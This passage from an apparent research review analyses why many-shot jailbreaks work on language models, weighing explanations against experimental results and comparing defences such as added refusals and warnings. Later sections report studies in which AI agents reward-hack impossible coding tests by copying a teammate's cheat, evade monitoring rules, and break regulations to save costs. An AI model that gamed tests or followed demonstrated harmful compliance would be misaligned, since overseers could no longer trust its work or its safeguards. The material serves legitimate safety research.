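The length of the training prompts is another possible reason. Anil and colleagues trained on up to 10 demonstrations and tested on up to 30. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on up to 49 harmful exchanges or 65 insults and tested on at most 48 of either, so no test prompt was longer than the longest training prompts. On the first set of harmful questions, the slope remained negative, and they estimate that jailbreaks would begin at around 256 demonstrations, in a prompt four times longer than the model could read. On that set, at least, the training may have increased the number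 of demonstrations a jailbreak needs without making jailbreaks impossible.

The training did little measurable harm to ordinary in-context learning. The model did as well as before on a test where it had to work out from examples how to label ones and zeros as odd or even. It also refused fewer harmless requests. In long, friendly conversations, however, AI judges preferred the original model's replies by more than two to one, apparently because the new ones contained less explanation. One labelling task is weak evidence that in-context learning was unharmed, especially as the training data had included number puzzles to protect it.

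Even so, the result weakens the worry that preventing the jailbreak must damage in-context learning. General copying circuits may still operate in the trained model, but something must now stop them from determining its answer when the pattern is harmful compliance. On the inference account, the model may now treat such a dialogue as something the user made up, and more demonstrations would not be evidence against that. Or the model may simply have learned to refuse whenever the prompt contains a long run of harmful answers.

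Ackerman and Panickssery also trained a model to predict the false assistant's replies, hoping this would force it to distinguish that speaker from itself. The training flattened the curves remarkably well, which fits the more interesting explanation, a motive to conform. They abandoned this variant because they feared the model might be learning the bad behaviour.

Their attempts to prevent the jailbreak by adding directions to the model's activations failed. These directions were associated with the user, the assistant or the model's recognition of its own writing. Weak interventions did not prevent the jailbreak, and strong ones also disrupted the model's normal use of the prompt. The jailbreak and ordinary in-context learning may share a mechanism, as Anil and colleagues suspected, but a crude intervention could also disrupt two separate mechanisms at once.

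### One refusal against many compliant answers

Changes to the prompt produce the most puzzling results. Anil and colleagues tried two on Claude 2.0 without retraining it. In one, they placed 20 examples of refusals before the attack. In the other, they warned the model before the attack, and again in similar words after the final question, that the question might be a trick to make it act against its values and that it was free to refuse.

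Chen and colleagues later tested a single safe demonstration (a harmful request and a short refusal) on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They placed it before the attack, in the middle of it, or after the final question.

| Added text | Harmful answers without it | Harmful answers with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.0, 205 demonstrations: | | |
| 20 refusals at the start | 61% | 54% |
| Warnings at the start and end | 61% | 2% |
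| Llama 3.1 8B, 32 demonstrations: | | |
| One refusal at the start | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| One refusal in the middle | 63.5% | 42.5% |
| One refusal at the end | 63.5% | 4.2% |

Chen and colleagues attribute the 63.5% rate to 32 demonstrations in one place and to 64 in another, so the baseline is a little uncertain, but the effect of position is far too large for this to matter. They found a similar reduction in Qwen 2.5 7B, from 39.5% to 3.5%. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave harmful answers only about 10% of the time to begin with, and the final refusal reduced this to 4–5%.

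Simple counting of evidence does not predict these results. One refusal can outweigh several compliant answers under simple counting, because the two kinds of example need not be equally informative. Suppose a source that nearly always complies would still refuse one harmful request in a thousand, while an ordinary assistant would refuse 99 in a hundred. One refusal then divides the odds that the examples come from the complying source by 990, which cancels about ten demonstrations that each double those odds. By the same arithmetic, 20 refusals should have cancelled about 200 demonstrations, nearly the whole attack on Claude 2.0, but they reduced its success by only seven percentage points. The position of a refusal also should not matter if the examples are independent evidence about a fixed source.

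An inference account can allow the source of the text to change partway through. Compliance after early refusals would then suggest that the assistant has changed, and a refusal at the end would suggest that it has changed back. Gupta and colleagues' coin experiments showed that some models give recent evidence more weight. However, if models discounted earlier evidence fast enough for one refusal to outweigh 32 demonstrations, the long rise in Claude 2.0's compliance would be hard to explain, although the two results come from different models.

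The copying account explains the effect of position better, provided that the relevant heads attend more to nearby text. In the toy model with equal attention, one refusal among 33 examples would get about 3% of the weight wherever it appeared. That fits the small effect of a refusal at the start but not the large effect of one at the end. The effect of the warnings is also hard to explain by copying, because they contained no refusal to repeat.

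The safe demonstration hardly made Llama refuse more harmless questions, although literal copying of the final refusal should have made it do so. With the demonstration attached, Llama's refusal rate on harmless questions that sound dangerous rose only from 9.0% to 9.2%, and its score on school mathematics fell only from 78.1 to 77.8. These results also rule out the possibility that Llama lost track of the question because the refusal came between the question and the answer. Llama applied what it took from the example mainly to harmful requests.

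On the inference account, a warning can outweigh hundreds of demonstrations if it changes what they are evidence of. Similarly, someone who learns that hundreds of letters are forged doesn't need as many genuine ones to change their mind. On the persona account, the warning reminds the model of the Assistant's values, and a final refusal shows the Assistant back in character. This explanation fits every row of the table, but only because it leaves open how strong any reminder should be.

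The warning's effect is also the result that best fits a social motive, since the warning tells the model that refusing is acceptable and complying would be a mistake. But post-training teaches models to follow instructions, and the warning is close to an instruction. To separate these explanations, researchers could compare a neutral statement that the dialogue is invented with an expression of disapproval that doesn't reveal where the dialogue came from, putting both in the same place in the prompt. Anil and colleagues added warnings at both ends of the prompt but refusals only at the start, so part of the gap between 2% and 54% may come from position.

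### Does the refusal reverse the drift?

Chen and colleagues observed that the model's activations drifted from the region typical of harmful prompts to the region typical of harmless ones, and they designed their countermeasure around this drift. They measured the drift along the two directions in which the activations for isolated prompts of both kinds varied most. They argue that if harmful demonstrations act like small steps of fine-tuning, a refusal acts like a step in the opposite direction.

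This explanation doesn't easily account for the effect of position. In their first-order approximation, the steps add up, so the order doesn't matter and a refusal should work about as well at the start as at the end. They suggest that refusals produce unusually strong and concentrated updates, which might explain why one refusal is enough but not why it has to come last.

The claim that the final refusal moves the harmful request back to its original region also conflicts with how models like Llama work. The activations at each token depend only on that token and earlier ones, so a demonstration placed after the request cannot change the request's activations. It can only affect what the model computes later, when it begins to answer. When Chen and colleagues tested the countermeasure, they measured harmful answers, not activations, so their results don't show whether any drift was reversed.

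The drift in the activations may still be part of the cause, but harmless demonstrations, or any long text, could produce a similar drift. And if a late refusal can prevent compliance while the request's representation stays as the attack left it, then that representation does not by itself determine the model's answer.

### Demonstrations combined with instructions

If example refusals were simply evidence that the assistant refuses, adding them to a defensive instruction should help, or at worst make no difference. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a role prompt, which told the model that it was a safe and harmless assistant, and a task prompt, which told it that its task was to give safe answers. The attacks used role-play, poems and similar tricks instead of long runs of demonstrations,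 so the study tests how models use refusals but not many-shot jailbreaking.

The table gives the change in the percentage of safe answers to one set of harmful requests when the researchers added three examples of refusals.

| Model | With the role prompt | With the task prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Pangu-Embedded-7B | +3.9 | −3.4 |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | +4.5 | −13.6 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | +2.2 | +0.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | −1.9 | −10.7 |
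| Qwen3-8B, reasoning mode | −13.2 | −15.9 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that demonstrations strengthen role prompts and weaken task prompts. The two types of prompt do differ in this table, but "opposite effects" is too strong. Their average for role prompts leaves out the reasoning model, while their average for task prompts includes it. When both averages include all five models, the change is −0.9 points for role prompts and −8.7 points for task prompts. Across all four sets of requests, the average changes are −0.9 points for role prompts and −4.0 points for task prompts.

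In six of the ten cases, showing a model three refusals made it less safe. If the model were only counting examples as evidence about their source, this could not happen, because a refusal should never favour a source that complies. Wang and colleagues propose that the examples draw attention away from the task instruction but reinforce a role. Prompt length alone does not explain the pattern, since three harmless questions and answers lowered Qwen-7B-Chat's safety by 21.2 points under the task prompt but raised Qwen3-8B's by 4.7.

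On some models, the role prompt had a much larger effect than the examples. By itself, it raised Qwen3-8B's rate of safe answers from 75.6% to 98.8%. Instructions can also have the opposite effect. Liu and colleagues found that Gemini was far more likely to imitate a log of bad advice when asked to. Models may use instructions and demonstrations in partly different ways, with an instruction determining how much the demonstrations count. If so, it would be wrong to describe a model as adding the evidence from both into a single running total.

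## Which observations separate the explanations, and which fit them all?

The four accounts remain viable after many experiments partly because they do not all answer the same question. Some describe what problem the model is solving and others describe how it solves it, so a result can support one account without being evidence against another.

### What is computed, how, and in what machinery

The neuroscientist David Marr proposed in 1982 that an information-processing system needs explaining at three levels. The computational level concerns the problem the system solves, the algorithmic level concerns the procedure and representations it uses, and the implementation level concerns the physical parts or software that carry out the procedure. A child with a pencil and a shop till can both add up prices, so they do the same thing at the computational level. They differ at the algorithmic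 level because the child adds decimal digits and carries tens, while the till works in binary. They also differ at the implementation level because the child uses pencil and paper, while the till uses a chip. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) applies these levels to language models, where the implementation level concerns the network's weights and units.

In the Bayesian account, a model's predictions match those of a reasoner who weighs up possible sources, whether or not anything in the network multiplies probabilities. Bigelow and colleagues ask, but don't answer, whether the model's procedure resembles Monte Carlo methods, which draw random samples of the possibilities, or variational methods, which replace a complicated set of beliefs with a simpler one. Their equation fits a model's average behaviour better than its individual answers. They compare this to groups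 of people whose combined judgments are close to ideal although the members' own judgments are not.

Some explanations describe a procedure the model might follow, such as copying the demonstrations or, as Chen and colleagues favour, treating them like a round of fine-tuning. Attention heads are the components that would carry out the copying, and a persona is one of the things the model might infer. These different kinds of explanation can be compatible. For example, the model could infer that it is writing the words of a reckless assistant by averaging over the demonstrations, with function-vector heads doing the averaging.

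A social motive fits in less easily because it is a rival claim about which problem the model is solving, winning approval rather than predicting what comes next. Disputes at this level can be hard to settle. *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (2020) gives the example of human language, where researchers disagree about whether the goal is to structure thought or to communicate. Finding the heads responsible for many-shot jailbreaking would not settle the question of motive, since a network that pursued approval would also need mechanisms for doing so.

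### Where the accounts do conflict

Literal copying can't explain answers on subjects the prompt never mentions. Copying a more abstract pattern, such as answering the question, might explain them. But a circuit that extracts the rule behind a set of examples and applies it to a new case does much of what the inference account describes.

If the model did exact Bayesian inference from independent examples, their order would not affect its output, but it does. It is reasonable to revise the account by assuming that the model gives recent examples more weight, or that it allows for the source changing partway through the text, but either assumption makes the account less precise and so harder to test.

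The persona account predicts that the model's behaviour will also change in ways the demonstrations don't show, whereas narrow task learning predicts that only the demonstrated behaviour will change. The two predictions are the same if the new persona differs from the old one only in never refusing, but then the persona account no longer differs from narrow task learning.

### The predictions side by side

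In the table below, "predicted" means that the account implies the observation with few added assumptions. "Compatible" means that the account allows the observation, or needs an extra assumption that has some independent support. "Awkward" means that the account needs an assumption invented just to explain the observation. "Copying" means repeating a pattern in the text, with or without the exact words.

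| Observation | Task inference | Copying | Persona | Social motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless tasks follow the same law | Predicted | Predicted | Compatible | Awkward |
| Swapping the speakers' labels leaves the slope unchanged | Compatible | Predicted | Compatible | Compatible |
| Many examples teach swapped answer labels | Predicted | Compatible | Compatible | Awkward |
| Varied topics transfer to a new one, a single topic does not | Predicted | Awkward | Compatible | Compatible |
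| Compliance grows over hundreds of demonstrations | Compatible | Compatible | Compatible | Awkward |
| Bad behaviour spills over to other traits | Compatible | Awkward | Predicted | Compatible |
| Steering and demonstrations add up | Predicted | Compatible | Predicted | Compatible |
| Long harmless text weakens refusals | Awkward | Awkward | Awkward | Awkward |
| Short warnings outweigh 205 demonstrations | Compatible | Awkward | Compatible | Predicted |

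Several of these cells are open to dispute. For solved logic puzzles, the persona account is marked "compatible" and the social account "awkward", which may look unfair because the puzzles involve neither a change of character nor anyone's approval. The marks differ because only the persona account includes a process for working out where a text comes from, and that process could also recognise a type of puzzle.

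The row on speakers' labels does not count against the persona or the social account, because models quickly relearn who is speaking. But invented labels produced flatter curves in a small Llama model even though the pattern in the text was the same, which is a problem for the copying account.

*Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Agarwal et al., 2024) found that when answer labels are swapped, as in the sentiment task, many examples can override biases from pre-training, whereas a few cannot. We would expect this result if evidence were overcoming a low prior. To explain it, the copying account has to rely on heads that carry the task, because a circuit that copies tokens couldn't decide which label to give a new sentence.

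Under the social account, topic variety could matter because approval for one kind of answer need not extend to another. The copying account explains the success of varied prompts more easily than the failure of single-topic ones. However, later tests on Llama and Qwen models found no consistent advantage for variety. If those tests are right, topic variety does little to separate the explanations.

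Many-shot jailbreaking grows more effective over hundreds of demonstrations. Inference from the demonstrations can explain this growth only if the model discounts repetitive evidence. A motive to conform has trouble explaining it, because the conformity that Rajasekaran and Vasileiou measured levelled off at about five participants.

The evidence of spillover comes mainly from short prompts and a few models. Other models showed no spillover, which counts against the persona account for those models, since that account should predict some.

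The additive effect of steering fits all four accounts, but one finding complicates it slightly. When Bigelow and colleagues calculated steering directions from prompts with several demonstrations and scaled them to equal length, the directions worked less well than ones calculated from a single question. They call this counter-intuitive and do not explain it.

None of the accounts explains the effect of length alone. The effect of warnings best fits a social motive, but obedience to instructions would also explain it.

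Adding up the cells in each column would be a mistake. The rows come from different models, and some of them overlap.

### When is "motive" the right word?

Suppose a dog scratches at the door every evening at six. It may want to go out, or it may be reacting to the clock. A wish to go out is the better explanation if the dog doesn't scratch when the door is already open, tries the window when the door is blocked, and gives up for a piece of meat but not for a dry biscuit. The dog's behaviour then depends on its consequences, changes when the dog needs another way to reach the same goal, and stops when the dog can pursue a goal it values more.

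Explaining many-shot jailbreaking by a motive to conform takes what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance. We treat a system as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and predict that it will act accordingly. For Dennett, the stance is justified by how well it predicts, not by whether the system feels anything. It works well for a chess program, whose moves are easier to predict from "it wants to protect its queen" than from its code, but adds very little for a thermostat. "The model wants to fit in" and "the model continues the pattern" both predict that compliance will rise with the number of demonstrations, so the motive is useful only if it predicts something that pattern continuation does not.

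Some models do show goal-like behaviour by these standards. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models choose a company's printer toner supplier. A regulation required a certified supplier, and certified suppliers cost nearly twice as much. Gemini 3 Flash obeyed the rule every time when the prompt mentioned no fine, 34% of the time when it mentioned a small fine and an unlikely audit, and every time when the fine was large and an audit likely. When the prompt stated the rule as a command, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen 3.5 Flash obeyed it almost regardless of the fine.

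Gemini's choices therefore varied with their consequences and traded the rule off against money. But the experimenters had supplied the goal by telling the models to watch costs, and that goal was to save money rather than to win approval. Other companies' fates mattered mostly as information about the risk. News that another firm had been caught raised Grok 4.1 Fast's compliance from 8% to 92%, whereas news that one had escaped an audit significantly lowered compliance in only two models. The same three tests could show a social motive, but only if approval replaced the fine.

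Even if a model passes all three tests, the motive might belong to a character it is writing. A novelist who wants only to write a good book can create a courtier who flatters, lies and schemes for the king's favour, and the courtier's behaviour will pass the tests. A model writing as an eager assistant could pass them in the same way. If the model then writes as a different character, the desire should persist only if it is the model's own.

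### An experiment that would decide

The deciding experiment would keep the demonstrated exchanges identical, word for word, and change only a short explanation of them. The behaviour should be harmless but discouraged by post-training, such as mild rudeness. The explanation would attribute the replies to the model itself in an earlier session, to another AI, or to people. It would also say what happens to the model's next answer:

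- nobody will see it;
- people will see it but will not react;
- people will applaud it if it matches the demonstrations;
- people will applaud it if it departs from them.

Three possible authors and four possible audiences make twelve conditions. Researchers would run each at several prompt lengths, with many wordings, and fit a curve to each condition.

Approval also indicates what the operator wants, so the prompt could say that a coin toss decided which answer the audience would applaud. The applause would then give no information about the task or about who wrote the demonstrations, though a model might still treat it as an instruction.

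On the copying account, all twelve curves should be the same, because the pattern never changes. On the inference account, the curves should depend on who wrote the replies but not on the audience. A model's own replies are the best evidence of what it will do next, another AI's are weaker evidence, and people's are probably weaker still, so the curves should become flatter in that order.

The persona account leads to the same prediction about authorship, but it also implies that other traits should change along with the rudeness. The audience should matter only as much as it would to the character, and a character who insults strangers may not care who is listening. If the model has a social motive, the audience should matter most. The demonstrations should have much less effect when nobody will see the answer, and the model should resist them when the audience approves of politeness.

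The important measurement is the slope of the curve, which shows how much each further demonstration raises the likelihood of rudeness. If applause raised that likelihood by the same amount at every prompt length, it would be a separate influence, like an added instruction. For applause to explain why many-shot prompts work, removing it must reduce the slope.

In the condition where the model is supposed to have written the replies itself, it may not treat them as its own. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested models by inserting text where their own output would appear. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9–35% of the insertions that contradicted its preferences, and it never said that its own text had been inserted. It often went back to its usual answer without identifying the text as foreign, so asking models whether they noticed would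 not remove the problem. Using replies the model actually wrote would help.

### The closest experiments so far

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, kept a demonstration the same and changed what agents read about it. AI agents received programming problems in which one visible test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade code written just to satisfy the test. Each agent could read a record of its teammates' work, which included a cheat. Among agents running GPT-5.6 Luna, 96% cheated when the record marked the cheat as accepted, compared with 68% when an added line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate.

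The agents responded to consequences, although most still cheated when the consequences were bad. They also cheated in different ways. In one experiment, every agent that cheated wrote its own code, which is hard to explain as literal copying.

But "accepted" meant that the code had passed the visible tests, so the label also revealed what worked. Among agents that saw no cheat, 30 of 68 cheated after reading a sentence explaining how acceptance worked, compared with 4 of 68 that didn't read it. Agents that want their work to pass would behave like this whether or not they cared about their teammates. When the cheating teammate recommended the cheat in a chat message, cheating did not increase (53 of 84 agents, compared with 54 without the message). A warning from an honest teammate reduced the number to 18, but the warning named the faulty test and the rule, so it supplied information as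 well as disapproval. Vaid suggests that the record may work as permission to cheat or as a source of methods, and the results give some support to both.

Authorship had a smaller effect, in a direction the inference account does not predict. All 84 agents copied an accepted cheat attributed to a teammate, and 72 of 84 copied the same cheat when it was attributed to their own earlier attempt. Both rates are so high that it is hard to judge how strong either effect is. A single accepted cheat raised cheating from 44% to 96%, a much steeper rise than the slow one in many-shot jailbreaking. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated.

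*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026) varied whether models were told they were being observed, again with impossible coding tasks. In 420 teams, a scripted teammate said that it had cheated, said that it had reported the problem, or kept silent. Half of the teams learned that a human auditor read their chat. A cheating teammate raised the overall cheating rate from 62.9% to 66.2%, and an honest one lowered it to 55.7%. Most of the change came from models that had not already settled on an answer. DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated 98.3% of the time when the teammate said it had cheated and 45.0% when the teammate said it had reported the problem.

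Cheating was 3 to 8 percentage points lower in the monitored teams, though Ozer and colleagues treat this comparison as exploratory. Being watched by an outsider might reduce cheating if the models cheated to fit in with a cheating teammate, but it might also do so if they feared being caught, and the difference appeared with honest and silent teammates too. Monitoring also roughly doubled the share of agents that broke the rule against discussing their tasks in the chat, from 3.2% to 6.3%. Some of the messages that broke the rule were addressed to the team lead. Telling a model that somebody is watching evidently also suggests that there is somebody to talk to, and an experiment designed to separate the explanations would have to prevent this.

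In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) varied only the stated source of an answer. They told four models that nine friends, nine experts or nine other language models had all given the same answer to a yes-or-no question. On a reading test, the models followed wrong answers from experts 36.5% of the time and wrong answers from other models 16.0% of the time. Friends had about as much influence as other models. This pattern fits a search for good evidence better than a wish to be liked, which should have given friends an advantage. Bajaj and Tiganj also think the models learned to treat expertise as evidence, since nothing in the prompts penalised disagreement.

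Telling a model that it wrote an answer seems to have little effect on how it judges that answer. In *Labels, Sources and Routes*, Satla and Nagaraj (2026) found that models rated an answer about 0.1 points higher on a seven-point scale when the prompt said they had written it. The models corrected wrong answers every time under either label, so the correction test could not show a difference. Ratings may also be a poor guide to behavior. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) reports that older models said they trusted human experts more than algorithms but relied on the algorithms when they had to choose.

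A motive to gain approval should also make a model selective about what it imitates. *Reading the Room* (2026) tests this by placing a model in a community that enforces one norm, such as using a smiley face, under threat of exclusion. Individual members have other habits that nobody enforces, such as writing in lower case. The models copied some of these habits too, although doing so gained them nothing. Pattern continuation explains this more easily than a wish to belong, but people also sometimes copy habits that gain them nothing.

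*NormGym* (2026) found that its models learned a group's norms mainly by breaking them, less by seeing others break them, and hardly at all from seeing others comply. One model watched 173 moves that contradicted its belief about a norm, but revised the belief only after its own violation. Many-shot jailbreaking also differs in that it does not seem to need this kind of feedback, since the prompt changes what models do by repeating the same behaviour, without showing penalties or rewards.
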